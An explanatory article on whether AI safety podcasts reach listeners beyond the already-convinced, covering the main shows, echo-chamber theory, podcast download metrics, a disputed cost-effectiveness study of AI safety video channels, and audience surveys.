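# Do AI Safety Podcasts Reach People Who Are Not Already Convinced?

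## What the question asks and which shows it concerns

AI safety podcasts are audio and video shows about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, especially the danger that AI systems could one day kill or permanently disempower most of humanity. Most of the people who make them take that danger seriously, but people disagree about whether the shows reach anyone who doesn't. Critics, many of whom share the worry, think the shows repeat an argument to people who accepted it years ago. The makers reply that some newcomers do find the shows, and that a show can be useful even if it reaches no newcomers.

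The shows come from the AI safety community, a fairly small group of people who work on, fund or closely follow efforts to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Many of them also belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about ten years trying to persuade elite institutions that the risk deserved attention. Efforts to reach the wider public came later. Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group ControlAI now sponsors popular video creators, told the newspaper of a "massive awareness gap with the public". *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes how researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, where they could argue with one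 another. In doing so, they avoided some of academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

Late in 2025, the team behind The 80,000 Hours Podcast announced in *Changes to the 80k podcast*, a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, that it expected about 80 percent of episodes to concern AI for the foreseeable future. Several regular listeners objected. One had recommended the show to dozens of people, but to nobody since it turned to AI. Another called it "a niche podcast for people who already think AI is very important" and feared that the team was "preaching to various existing choirs", since people with decision-making power but no settled view of AI would never listen. Someone replying for the show said the answer depended on whether a show aims to persuade people who doubt the case or to supply useful material to people who come to accept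 it by some other route. They also conceded that the show had narrowed too far and needed more unexpected guests.

### The kinds of show

A research-interview show has the narrowest purpose. Daniel Filan launched AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, in December 2020 ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat that could permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential). He interviews researchers about their work to learn "why it's been written and how it might reduce the risk". Some episodes, such as those on the legal liability of AI companies or on AI journalism, would make sense to most educated listeners. Many others, such as those on infra-Bayesian physicalism or singular learning theory, require technical training. Those episodes would serve Filan's purpose even if only a few thousand researchers and students heard them.

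The 80,000 Hours Podcast is run by a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large positive effect. 80,000 Hours promises long interviews on the gravest problems facing humanity and "how you can use your career to solve them", with guests who weigh the case for and against working on each problem. Older episodes covered air pollution, lead poisoning, pregnancy and the evolution of depression, but those from late 2025 on are mostly about AI. The team now also wants to inform people who make decisions about AI without a background in the technology. That requires reaching outsiders, though a specific and fairly senior group of them, so the complaint that AI safety podcasts preach to the choir matters for this show in a way it doesn't for AXRP.

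Institutes also run shows. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that makes grants, educates and lobbies on AI policy, produces a weekly podcast hosted by Gus Docker. Recent guests have discussed addictive AI companions, chatbots as rivals to the family, and whether AI can cure cancer. Miotti argued on the show for a global ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that could outsmart humans. A parent with no interest in extinction risk might well choose the episode on chatbots.

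Liron Shapira, a software engineer and startup founder, set up Doom Debates to change minds. Its Apple Podcasts listing gives the show's mission as "to raise mainstream awareness of imminent extinction from AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) and to build a place for high-quality debate. In his 2026 fundraising appeal, *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, he wrote that he wants everyone to hold a thoughtful position on extinction risk, ideally one that puts it at 1 percent or higher. He argues with Nobel and Turing laureates, interviews strangers in the street, and has appeared on Dr. Phil and on Steve Bannon's War Room. By his own standard, the show would fail if its audience were small or already agreed with him.

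Erik Torenberg and Nathan Labenz started The Cognitive Revolution with a different interest. Their weekly show interviews "the builders on the edge of AI", and in their founding statement they promised to bring out differing opinions and follow them as they change. People who come to hear about AI products can also hear about the risks.

The last group is general-interest shows, which have a broad audience and sometimes cover AI risk. One example is Sam Harris's Making Sense. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom came on to talk about existential risk, he and Harris also discussed utilitarianism, nuclear deterrence and whether we live in a computer simulation. Regular listeners could hear about existential risk without having looked for it.

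The boundaries between these kinds of show are not sharp. A specialist show's main subject is AI risk or AI safety research, and AXRP and Doom Debates clearly qualify. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, lists 80,000 Hours among shows with many safety episodes but counts only its "AI episodes", a qualification that made more sense before the change of direction. Some specialist shows are meant for beginners. The host of Consistently Candid says that it and John Sherman's For Humanity both aim to explain AI safety to non-experts. Such shows can still end up with an audience of people who already know the material and enjoy hearing it explained well.

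The shows also share guests and whole episodes. Labenz has been a guest on 80,000 Hours and on Consistently Candid, Shapira has been on The Cognitive Revolution, and both the Future of Life Institute and 80,000 Hours have put interviews from The Cognitive Revolution on their own feeds. Adding up the shows' audiences would probably count many people several times.

### Three senses of "already convinced"

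"Already convinced" can mean that a person has heard the argument for catastrophic risk, accepts it, or belongs to the AI safety community. People often fit one of these descriptions without fitting all three.

An engineer who builds AI systems might have heard the argument a dozen times and think it wrong. She is an insider in having heard it, but she neither accepts it nor belongs to the AI safety community. A retired teacher who heard Bostrom on Making Sense and has worried ever since accepts the argument, but he knows nobody in the field and would not appear in any survey of the community. Members of the community don't necessarily agree with the argument either. Quintin Pope explained his research on AXRP, according to Filan's episode list, and has also taken the opposing side in a debate with Shapira.

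People who have heard a lot about AI may still not have heard the argument for AI safety. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours post wrote that most people they knew outside EA were sick of the subject of AI. Someone can be tired of news about chatbots without ever having heard the claim that a very capable system with the wrong goals might resist correction.

Each sense matches something that a show's makers want. Miotti's awareness gap concerns people who have not heard the argument, while Shapira's 1 percent concerns people who have heard it and are unmoved. A career show can usefully reach listeners who accept the argument but have never acted on it, though a campaigner would count them as already convinced. An audience figure or survey answer therefore means little unless we know which of these groups it is meant to measure.

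### Bubbles, echo chambers and the choice of what to hear

Selective exposure is the tendency to choose media that agree with what one already believes. Subscribing to a podcast and listening for two or three hours at a time is a strong form of it. The 80,000 Hours team thinks this differs by platform. In its view, YouTube viewers seldom find new episodes through subscriptions, and the recommendation system can bring a well-made interview to new viewers even if it bores regular listeners. Even if that is right, the new viewers may already be convinced, since recommendation systems tend to offer people more of what they have already watched.

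In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) defines an epistemic bubble as a network of sources that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. He attributes these bubbles to two forces, selective exposure and filtering by outside agents such as censors or personalizing algorithms. Every source in a bubble can be excellent. Nguyen gives the example of relying on a circle of reliable professors of aesthetics, from whom he would hear about every new development in opera but not that his country was sliding into fascism.

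A bubble also inflates confidence. Suppose someone assembles a group of advisers because they all believe in the Paleo diet. Their unanimous praise of the diet is then worth very little, even if each of them reached the belief independently, because the method of selection guaranteed it. The same holds for a host who books guests because they take AI risk seriously: ten of them agreeing that the risk is serious tells a listener little more than one would. (Agreement within a group is not always worthless, as Nguyen grants. If people chose well whom to trust, their numbers count for something.)

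Members of an echo chamber, by contrast, hear of other voices but distrust them in advance. Nguyen takes the idea from a study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of the radio host Rush Limbaugh, who attacked the mainstream media so consistently that his followers had a reason to dismiss its reporting. Nguyen's definition requires a large gap in trust between members and non-members, which insiders create by discrediting outsiders and inflating one another's authority. Membership must also require agreement with core beliefs that support the gap. In practice, he thinks, echo chambers also turn criticism into support. A leader predicts that outsiders will deny the doctrine, and when they do, members trust the leader more because the prediction came true.

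Someone in a bubble can get out by hearing what was missing, but someone in an echo chamber may come away from the same encounter more certain than before. Nguyen thinks a trusting relationship with an outsider helps people in echo chambers. Studies of media diets often find that people do see material from the other side, which is evidence against bubbles but leaves the question of echo chambers open. Counting the critics on AI safety podcasts has the same limit. One listener in the 80,000 Hours thread urged the team to invite people who doubt that today's language models lead to human-level AI, partly so that hosts and audience would work out "why, exactly, these guests are wrong". Such an interview could be an honest intellectual exercise or a ritual in which the critic is expected to lose, and only listening to the conversation would settle which.

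Both labels should be applied with caution. Scholars have used them so loosely, according to *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025), that their findings sometimes cannot be compared. A bubble also depends on everything a person reads and hears, so an AXRP listener who works among skeptical colleagues is not in one, even if Filan's guests all hold similar views. Distrust can also be sound. A host who warns that AI companies profit from playing down risk is pointing to a real conflict of interest. According to Nguyen, the fault begins when people discredit outsiders merely for being outsiders, regardless of how reliable they are.

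### Whose disagreement would count

Whether a show leaves out relevant voices depends on which voices are relevant, and four groups recur in arguments about AI risk.

Skeptics doubt that AI will soon be very capable, that it poses a catastrophic risk, or both. Listeners asked 80,000 Hours for guests who would question the path from current systems to general intelligence, including the AI researchers François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun. Someone who doubts that path may still think that a truly general AI would be dangerous.

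AI ethics researchers study the present harms of AI, such as bias, surveillance and labor conditions, and often object to the focus on extinction. *AI safety on whose terms?*, an article in the journal *Science*, argues that companies were putting money into technical safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems, and that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate. Someone with this view can believe that AI is already powerful and dangerous, and disagree with people focused on extinction largely about whose injuries should come first.

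Accelerationists think AI should advance faster and under fewer restrictions. Their dispute with the safety community was prominent enough for 80,000 Hours to make an episode about the "growing rift" between the two camps, with Labenz as the guest. Labenz is an observer of that rift, so a listener who hears him describe the accelerationist position does not hear an accelerationist defend it.

Internal dissenters are the easiest group to overlook. They accept that AI could be catastrophic but dispute how likely that is, why it would happen or what to do about it. Safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) most often described an AI with the wrong goals taking over, but some rejected the assumptions behind that scenario, and others worried more about instability, extreme inequality or a collapse of human institutions. The philosopher Toby Ord comes close to being an internal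 dissenter. A commenter who wanted more outside perspectives on 80,000 Hours praised his episode because Ord, a central figure in EA, cast doubt on trends in AI progress that many in the movement take for granted. Dean Ball is harder to place. The message of his episode was that AI is a huge deal and that governments should not regulate it yet, which a safety advocate may hear as internal dissent and an accelerationist may hear as support.

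These differences affect any count. A show full of internal dissenters can sound quarrelsome to its regular audience and unanimous to an ethics researcher.

### Two questions, four possible answers

The complaint that AI safety podcasts preach to the choir combines two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the shows reach outsiders, which requires a definition of "outsider." The second is whether listeners, whoever they are, hear serious critics make their case. A show could do both, only one, or neither.

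| | Little serious disagreement | Strong critics, fairly heard |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly insiders listen** | A choir. Members learn news and vocabulary, and their confidence may grow faster than their evidence. | A seminar. Nobody new arrives, but people who work on the problem have their assumptions tested. |
| **Many outsiders listen** | A campaign. Newcomers learn the argument and may have no answer to the first good objection. | A public debate. Newcomers meet the argument and its best opponents together, and some will side with the opponents. |

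Download counts don't show whether a podcast is a choir or a seminar, and guest lists don't show whether it is a seminar or a public debate. No one corner of the table is right for every show. AXRP could fulfil its purpose entirely as a seminar. Shapira's own account of what Doom Debates is for requires a public debate, and he must accept that it may not go his way. The 80,000 Hours team wants to equip people who already care and also to inform officials and executives who have no settled view, and an episode that serves one group well may bore or lose the other.

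## What download, viewing and listener-survey figures show

Most podcast hosts can't tell how many people listened to an episode. An app downloads the episode from a server, sometimes long before anyone presses play. The server records the request, but most podcast apps never report whether anyone played the file or deleted it unheard. Hosts therefore count downloads and supplement those counts with whatever data Spotify, Apple and YouTube provide about activity in their own apps. These figures measure different things, and none of them measures what listeners believed beforehand.

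### What counts as a download

IAB Tech Lab, a nonprofit consortium that writes technical standards for digital advertising, sets the rule for counting podcast downloads. According to IAB UK's *Podcast measurement*, the current version is 2.2, released in May 2024. In July 2026, IAB Tech Lab (2026) opened a draft of version 2.3 for public comment until August 19. The draft extends the rule to video episodes distributed through the same open feeds as audio but leaves its core unchanged, according to the trade site PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab forces video podcasts under the same download counting rules* (2026).

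Podcast downloads are counted from the server's log of requests, whereas other digital media usually keep an open connection to the viewer's device, according to IAB Tech Lab's *Podcast Technical Measurement Guidelines*. The company doing the counting first removes requests that probably don't come from a person, such as those from known bots and data centers. It then removes requests that fetched less than one minute of the episode, or less than all of it if the episode is shorter than a minute. It groups the remaining requests by IP address, which identifies an internet connection, and user agent, a line of text that identifies the app and device. Repeated requests from the same pair within 24 hours count as one download. PPC Land gives the example of ten requests from six user agents behind one IP address, which count as six downloads and six "podcast consumers". The requests could come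 from six colleagues in an office, or from fewer people with several devices each.

The 24-hour limit can be interpreted in more than one way. For example, one phone might request the same episode at 10:00 p.m. on Monday, 3:00 a.m. on Tuesday, 10:15 p.m. on Tuesday and 11:15 p.m. on Wednesday. A company that starts a new period at midnight counts the first, second and fourth requests. A company that opens a 24-hour window at the first request counts the first, third and fourth. If the company restarts the window at every request, it counts only the first and fourth. The draft includes all three methods, so one person's requests for one episode can count as either two or three downloads.

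Technical problems also make download counts less reliable. When a host changes the web address of an old file, some apps treat it as a new episode and download it again. In 2020, a change in how the Apple Watch identified itself let duplicate downloads past the filters, which inflated totals until the companies noticed. Counts from two certified companies can differ by up to 5 percent, which is considered normal.

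According to IAB Tech Lab's *FAQ podcast measurement guidelines & compliance*, the working group behind the rule avoided the word "listens" because analytics companies usually can't know whether anyone listened. The one-minute threshold may matter most for judging whether podcasts reach outsiders, because a newcomer who gives up on a three-hour AXRP interview after two minutes of mathematics counts as one download, the same as a researcher who finishes it.

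Platforms can see more inside their own apps. Since June 2026, Spotify has counted a podcast play only after at least 30 seconds of listening or watching, PPC Land reports. Subscriber counts can include people who have not opened the show for years. When a show adds up its subscribers across platforms, anyone who follows it on both Spotify and YouTube is counted twice. Hours of listening come closest to measuring attention, although a hundred hours can come from a hundred people listening for an hour each or five people listening for twenty.

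### What the shows publish

80,000 Hours has published podcast figures going back to 2020. The yearly totals below come from its review of 2023 to mid-2025, and the later subscriber count comes from its late 2025 post about changes to the podcast team and hiring plans. The two descriptions of reach come from recruitment notices, *Open positions to grow our podcast team* (80,000 Hours, 2025) and a list of vacancies on the EA Forum (80,000 Hours, 2026).

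| The 80,000 Hours Podcast | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers on Apple Podcasts, Spotify and YouTube | 32,369 | 2020 |
| | 99,416 | 2024 |
| | about 127,000 | November 2025 |
| Hours of listening and watching, all feeds | 128,881 | 2020 |
| | 306,205 | 2023 |
| | 374,880 | 2024 |
| | 560,000 (annual rate) | June 2025 |
| Reach of its episodes, in its own words | "tens or hundreds of thousands" | October 2025 |
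| | "tens of thousands" | August 2026 |

The last two rows are phrases from job advertisements, neither of which defines reach, so they are weak evidence of a fall. The subscriber and hour counts are more reliable. In all of 2024 the show had fewer than four hours of listening per subscriber, although a single interview often lasts two or three. Subscribers themselves must have averaged even less, because some of those hours came from people who don't subscribe. Either most subscribers seldom listen or a small group does most of the listening.

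The show released 45 interviews in 2024. If they averaged two and a half hours, someone who heard all of them in full would have listened for about 112 hours, and the same total of 374,880 hours would equal the listening of roughly 3,300 such people. The real audience was certainly larger and heard less of the show on average. A hundred thousand people may have tried the show that year, so estimates of its "reach" depend heavily on whether the word means trying the show or listening regularly.

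Video accounts for most of the recent growth. The team began releasing filmed interviews in late 2024, and total hours rose 22 percent that year while listening on Spotify and Apple stayed mostly flat. YouTube's share of the total rose from 20 percent in 2024 to 64 percent in June 2025. This growth would be little evidence of newcomers if regular listeners had just switched from audio to video, but they seem to have stayed with audio while other people, or the same people at other times, watched on YouTube. Monthly hours broke the previous record by 43 percent in March 2025 and by another 59 percent in June, which puts June at 71,000 hours or more. The 36 percent outside YouTube comes to about 25,000 hours, close to an average month in 2024.

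Viewers who are new to the show may already know the arguments about AI risk, because YouTube bases its recommendations partly on what people have watched before. 80,000 Hours suspects that its YouTube growth is less valuable than growth elsewhere would be, because the YouTube audience "may be less engaged". Lower engagement could be a sign that the show is reaching newcomers, since people who have never thought about AI risk would probably also seem less engaged than someone who has subscribed for eight years. It could also just mean that many viewers leave early.

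80,000 Hours' *Producer* (2026), a job description, names staff at leading AI companies and people who work on AI policy as the show's intended audience. The organization says it regularly hears from such listeners that the episodes help them in their work. This feedback is evidence that the show reaches people with influence. Many of them have presumably already heard the argument for AI safety, though some may reject it. In the 2025 notice, the team also wanted someone to find out who engages with its episodes and what gaps they have in their knowledge, which suggests that it did not yet know this well.

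Filan calls AXRP's listener base small, which fits a show that assumes technical training. Directory sites publish listener numbers for almost any show. Rephonic covers three million podcasts, and its page for the *80,000 Hours Podcast with Rob Wiblin* gives a figure for listeners per episode. These figures are modeled estimates, made without access to the servers that deliver the episodes, so they aren't enough to establish whether a show's audience is large, let alone who is in it.

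### Putting a value on minutes watched

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch tried to compare AI safety channels, including podcasts. Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, including videos about AI safety, and Abramovitch distributes some of its money. They modeled the study on GiveWell, which compares charities by the good they do per dollar. They also posted it on the EA Forum as *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, where several of the creators they had ranked disputed the numbers.

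Abramovitch, who did most of the analysis, wanted a single unit that a donor could buy. He started from the viewer-minute, which is one minute of video watched by one person. A script collected the views and length of every video on a channel from YouTube. For each video, he multiplied views by length, then by 33 percent, the share of a video he assumed the average view covered, based on conversations with creators. When creators sent him their watch data, he used that instead.

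He then multiplied the viewer-minutes by three weights of his own choosing:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is audience quality. A person picked at random from the world scores 1, and someone with more influence or resources scores higher. At the extremes, Abramovitch gives 0 to a viewer who is about to die alone and perhaps a billion to an audience of only the US president. Most real channels should fall between 1 and 10.

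Qf measures how well a video conveys its message and how much the message matters, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If one minute of his average video is worth ten minutes of another video, the other video scores 0.1.

Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close a video's message is to the one the donor wants to spread. A donor who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause in AI development and −1 to one calling for AI to be developed as fast as possible. Abramovitch called Qm the most subjective of the three measures and invited readers to use their own numbers.

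Finally, Abramovitch divided the viewer-minutes by cost. He counted unpaid work at the salary the person could have earned elsewhere and subtracted income from advertisements and sponsors. He put Robert Miles's cost, for example, at $100,000 a year for ten years. The Cognitive Revolution had spent about $750,000 and earned about $500,000, so he divided its viewer-minutes by the remaining $250,000.

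Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. By comparison, Abramovitch calculated that paying people the average global wage to watch videos would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and that a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 8, or 24 after adjusting for its mostly American audience. The best results came from AI Species, a channel of short documentaries; The Cognitive Revolution; and well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and very short clips did worse, and Doom Debates ranked third from the bottom.

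An episode's total viewing time depends heavily on how much of it people watch. If a two-hour episode has 10,000 views and viewers watch a third of it on average, it gets 400,000 viewer-minutes. If they watch 12 percent, it gets 144,000, nearly two thirds less.

The averages also don't show how viewing time is spread across the audience. If 10,000 people watch an average of 12 percent of a two-hour video, they might all leave during the introductions, after a little over 14 minutes, or 1,200 might watch to the end while 8,800 leave at once. Total viewing time is the same in both cases, but the second audience contains a loyal core and a large group who may have been curious outsiders.

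### What Trazzi and others disputed

Michaël Trazzi, who hosts The Inside View, an interview podcast about AI safety, and posts clips of AI interviews on TikTok, responded with a list of corrections. He had an interest in the outcome, because the study had ranked his work low and Abramovitch had earlier criticized the Manifund grant that paid for his clips. But much of what he said can be checked, and some of it seriously undermines the ranking.

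His most important point for podcasts was that 33 percent is far too high an estimate of how much of an episode people watch. On his own channel, viewers watched about 40 percent of a good 12-minute video with 40,000 views, but an average of only 12 percent of his most viewed podcasts. If other long interviews perform similarly, the study's estimates of viewing time are about three times too high for podcasts without real watch data. Abramovitch replied that he had begun to work out separate rates for different lengths but stopped because creators were sending him actual numbers. This corrected the data for creators who responded, but the 33 percent assumption remained for the rest.

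The correction makes podcasts look worse by the study's own measure, but each viewer still watches them for longer. At Trazzi's two rates, 10,000 views of a 12-minute video yield 48,000 viewer-minutes, a third of the two-hour podcast's total. A podcast's length can make up for the smaller share of it that people watch, so the low ranking of long podcasts must also come from how few people click on them, what they cost and how Abramovitch weighted them.

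Trazzi's second correction was to the study's figure for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, 17 million views at a cost of $500,000. He added up the views in the podcast's playlist and found about 1 million. The rest came from the institute's other videos, including three about autonomous weapons and nuclear war that had about 12 million views in total. Abramovitch confirmed that he had calculated the figure for the whole channel, said the institute had not yet replied to him, and agreed that the estimate had wide error bars. He later said this figure had required the most estimating.

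A second analysis in the comments shows that the effect on the ranking is large. Michael Dickens, another reader, recalculated the results to test whether they depended on the choice of unit. He used views per dollar, and then the geometric mean of views per dollar and viewer-minutes per dollar, each relative to the average channel. Among the ten channels, those run by podcast hosts ranked as follows.

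| Channel | Views per dollar | Rank | Combined score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 1 | 0.85 | 5 |
| Future of Life Institute | 35 | 4 | 1.06 | 3 |
| The Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 5 | 1.02 | 4 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 8 | 0.27 | 7 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 10 | 0.06 | 10 |

The institute's figure of 35 views per dollar depends on counting 17 million views. With 1 million views and the same $500,000, its podcast gets 2 views per dollar and drops from fourth place to ninth. The Cognitive Revolution's position also depends on an accounting choice. If its sponsors' money were not subtracted from its costs, its score would fall to a third of its current value. The podcast is long and did well, which does not fit well with the conclusion that long podcasts do badly. Abramovitch softened that conclusion in the discussion of *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*,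 writing that he wanted to make only "a very weak claim" for videos of 5 to 30 minutes because the sample was too small.

Apart from Trazzi's TikTok clips, the study covered only YouTube. Leaving out audio affects podcasts more than other channels, but this gap got less attention. Nathan Labenz told Abramovitch that The Cognitive Revolution got more engagement from people who only listen, and Abramovitch promised to analyze audio next. For The 80,000 Hours Podcast, four fifths of all listening and watching in 2024 took place outside YouTube. The study can therefore compare podcasts' videos with other videos, but it can't show that podcasts hold less attention overall.

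Other errors made channels look less cost-effective. Miles reported that his channel had 46.4 million minutes of watch time, against the study's estimate of 31.6 million, and that he had received about $300,000 in grants, not the $1 million the study counted as his costs, which included the value of unpaid work. Trazzi's own TikTok total was too low by a factor of ten. He and Abramovitch blamed each other. Abramovitch had asked for viewer-minutes and received views, and Trazzi had been away from his computer on the day the study was due to appear. They also disagreed about his costs until Trazzi accepted Abramovitch's figure of $26,000, which included weeks of work before the grant. With corrected viewing time, his clips got 160 viewer-minutes per dollar before any weighting, compared with 18 in the study.

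Trazzi's third objection was that some of the podcasts had bought views through advertising, which he said a reader could detect by comparing likes with views. An episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes has far fewer likes per view than a video that people find for themselves. If almost all of a video's views come from advertisements, its score per dollar just reflects the price of advertisements. Abramovitch answered that paid promotion gives no unfair advantage because it is counted in a show's costs, and that The Cognitive Revolution openly promoted its videos this way. Another commenter doubted that people who had not chosen a video would be as valuable an audience as those who had. Chen agreed that advertisements by default reach less engaged people, but said they might work better for reaching people who have never heard of AI safety.

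Chen's remark changes how the view counts should be read. Bought views are probably poor value for a donor who wants to attract future researchers, but they can help a show reach people outside its usual audience, even if those people watch only the first minute of an interview. The ratio of likes to views can't be used to distinguish uninterested outsiders from bots, because neither clicks the like button.

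Liron Shapira, whose Doom Debates did poorly in every version, objected to the time frame. He judges the show by the chance that it keeps growing until it influences the wider discussion of AI, which a snapshot of its early years misses. That is a reasonable objection for investors, but possible future growth isn't evidence about who listens now.

### An audience of influential people

Abramovitch described the audience weight, Qa, as roughly "the people we care most about reaching", and he gave particular weight to people who could go into technical work on AI safety. The formula therefore does not reward a show for reaching new people as such. He and Chen considered using income as a stand-in for audience quality, which would have made the average American count about seven times as much as the average person. They rejected it as too crude, since they would rather attract a poor computer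 science student at MIT than a mid-level real estate developer in Miami.

The developer is much more likely than the student to be an outsider. He may never have heard the argument that AI could kill most of humanity, while she may have heard it in her first week on campus, accepted it and joined a club. The formula gives her the higher weight whether or not she was already convinced, because it doesn't account for what viewers believed before watching. A show that spoke only to talented students who were already convinced would therefore score very well on Qa.

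Abramovitch based the weight that made the most difference on a poll of about fifty insiders and their acquaintances, whom he asked which AI safety creators they watched or liked. All of them named Robert Miles, usually first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch therefore rated Miles's audience at 12, against 4 for Rational Animations, an animated channel with far more views. He had messaged four acquaintances in AI safety and met the rest over three days at Mox, a coworking space in San Francisco, and at a weekly social evening. He acknowledged that this skewed the answers toward San Francisco and AI safety.

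Trazzi saw that the reasoning was circular. People near the field named Miles, this was taken to mean that his viewers were the people who matter, and his score went up as a result. Trazzi also pointed out that Miles was for years almost the only person doing this kind of work on YouTube, so anyone who entered the field early would remember him. The poll is still decent evidence that a video series can bring people into the field, since the three people with careers were presumably not part of the community when they first watched. But it can't show how many of Miles's viewers were like them.

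Quality weights like these can affect the result more than the measured viewing figures do. Trazzi's channel had a combined quality of 0.2 in the study, but Trazzi used the same definitions and got 2.7. For the two-hour episode with 144,000 viewer-minutes, that is the difference between 28,800 adjusted minutes and nearly 390,000, and more viewing data would not settle which is right. Trazzi supported his number partly by noting that advertisers paid $14.80 per thousand views on his channel, which he took as a sign of a well-off and attentive audience, but advertisers pay for spending power.

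One reader, Dickens, asked how much of each channel's viewing was "preaching to the converted" and suggested estimating it from spikes in views. If a channel usually gets 10,000 views and one video gets 100,000, this method would count 10,000 of them as regular viewers and the other 90,000 as new people. YouTube also tells creators which views come from subscribers and how many new subscribers each video brings, so a study could give less weight to subscribers' views and more to videos that bring in new subscribers. Both methods would identify people new to a channel, but they wouldn't show which of those people had come from a similar channel. Trazzi's impression is that regular viewers of AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels that make them.

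Abramovitch was not very interested in separating viewers who were already convinced from the rest. He replied that people seem to need one to three years of contact with EA material before they change careers, so minutes watched by people who already accept the argument can be worthwhile. Another commenter disagreed and said he would prefer 20 million views of 25 seconds on TikTok to 500,000 half-hour views of The Cognitive Revolution, although the second amounts to almost twice as many minutes. He thought many viewers of the long show were already doing something about AI or simply enjoyed the show, whereas a TikTok clip might be the only thing a person ever saw about AI safety. Neither man had data on how many viewers of either format had already heard the argument.

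Over two and a half years, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and on sponsoring YouTube creators. It cut back after an analysis found that the advertisements did not attract "particularly promising users" cheaply enough. That standard is reasonable for an organization that wants to fill important jobs, but by that measure an advertisement could count as a disappointment even if it reached many ordinary people who had never thought about the subject.

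### What the surveys asked

Platforms give creators rough demographic data about their viewers. Trazzi learned from TikTok that 88 percent of his audience there was over 25, 61 percent was over 35, and a third lived in the United States. The data doesn't include viewers' opinions about AI, so creators have to ask their audience to learn them.

Filan asked AXRP's listeners to complete a survey in June 2023. People who tried one episode, found the argument unconvincing and never came back are unlikely to answer a survey like this, and they are the ones who could say how the show sounds to an outsider.

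80,000 Hours surveyed its users in 2022 and summarized the results for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The survey covered everything 80,000 Hours does, including its career advice and job listings. Two thirds of respondents were men, nearly half were between 25 and 34, and more than nine in ten had at least a college degree. The summary does not separate podcast listeners from website readers and people who had received advice.

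Of these respondents, 61 percent had already heard of effective altruism when they came across 80,000 Hours. This is limited evidence that the audience was already convinced, because 80,000 Hours gathered the sample largely from people already connected to it. It advertised the survey three times in its newsletter and twice on its podcast, as well as on the EA Forum and in EA groups on Facebook. Staff also wrote to people they had advised and to people whose careers they believed they had changed. On Reddit, the survey went to the audiences of three forums, one for effective altruism, one for readers of Slate Star Codex, a blog that had long discussed AI risk, and one for fans of Sam Harris. Recruiting through the channels a survey asks about produces selection bias, because people who already use those channels are the most likely to answer. The Harris forum was probably the most likely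 of the three to supply people from outside the movement, but many of its members would have heard his conversations about AI risk.

Up to 39 percent of respondents had not heard of effective altruism before they found 80,000 Hours, even though the recruitment drive favored people who had. In a skim of the written answers, the most common ways people had first heard of the movement included sponsored mentions by YouTube creators such as Tom Scott, newspaper articles, the philosopher Peter Singer, and Harris's podcast and meditation app, all of which have a general audience. The answers about how people first heard of 80,000 Hours itself are of little use because a software fault led many respondents to skip the question.

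The survey asked respondents to choose among five levels of engagement with effective altruism, and it listed "subscribing to The 80,000 Hours Podcast" as an example of moderate engagement. An economist who subscribed for the interviews on air pollution and thought the rest was nonsense could have chosen that level. The 34 percent of respondents who did choose it may therefore include some people who are hardly part of the movement, and there is no way to tell how many.

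When asked which problems they considered most pressing, 59 percent of respondents chose AI safety and policy, 49 percent chose climate change, and 47 percent chose poverty and health. They were also asked whether they broadly agreed with the basic ideas of effective altruism. Both questions were about current views, and the published summary includes no question about what respondents thought of AI risk before they first listened or read. The results therefore can't be used to separate people who were already worried about AI from people the podcast persuaded.

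## What community surveys say about podcasts as influences

Audience figures don't measure what listeners went on to do. Researchers can also survey people who joined the effective altruism movement or who now work on catastrophic risks, and ask how they got there. Some surveys ask where a person first heard of an idea or movement, while others ask which things mattered for their involvement or career. A podcast can be named by few people as their first exposure but by many as an influence, because people often find a show like AXRP only after something else has made them curious.

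The longest record comes from the EA Survey, which began in 2014. The research organization Rethink Priorities now runs it, and the newest edition dates from the end of 2024. A reader commenting on Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a digest of the survey's results, asked why there had been none in 2025. The latest answers therefore predate most of The 80,000 Hours Podcast's growth on YouTube and its shift to covering mainly AI.

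### Where people first heard of effective altruism

In the 2024 survey, respondents picked one answer from a fixed list. Personal contact came first at 17.9 percent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 15.8 percent and books, articles and blog posts at 12.7 percent. Another 136 people picked a podcast, including 8.6 percent of white respondents and 2.9 percent of everyone else, so podcasts accounted for less than a tenth of the sample. Rethink Priorities then sorted the podcast answers by show and published percentages, from which the number of people can be calculated.

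| Podcast through which people first heard of effective altruism | Share of the 136 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Making Sense (Sam Harris) | 50.7% | 69 |
| The Tim Ferriss Show | 8.8% | 12 |
| Rationally Speaking | 7.4% | 10 |
| The Ezra Klein Show | 5.1% | 7 |
| Respondent didn't name the show | 13.2% | 18 |
| All other shows together | about 15% | about 20 |

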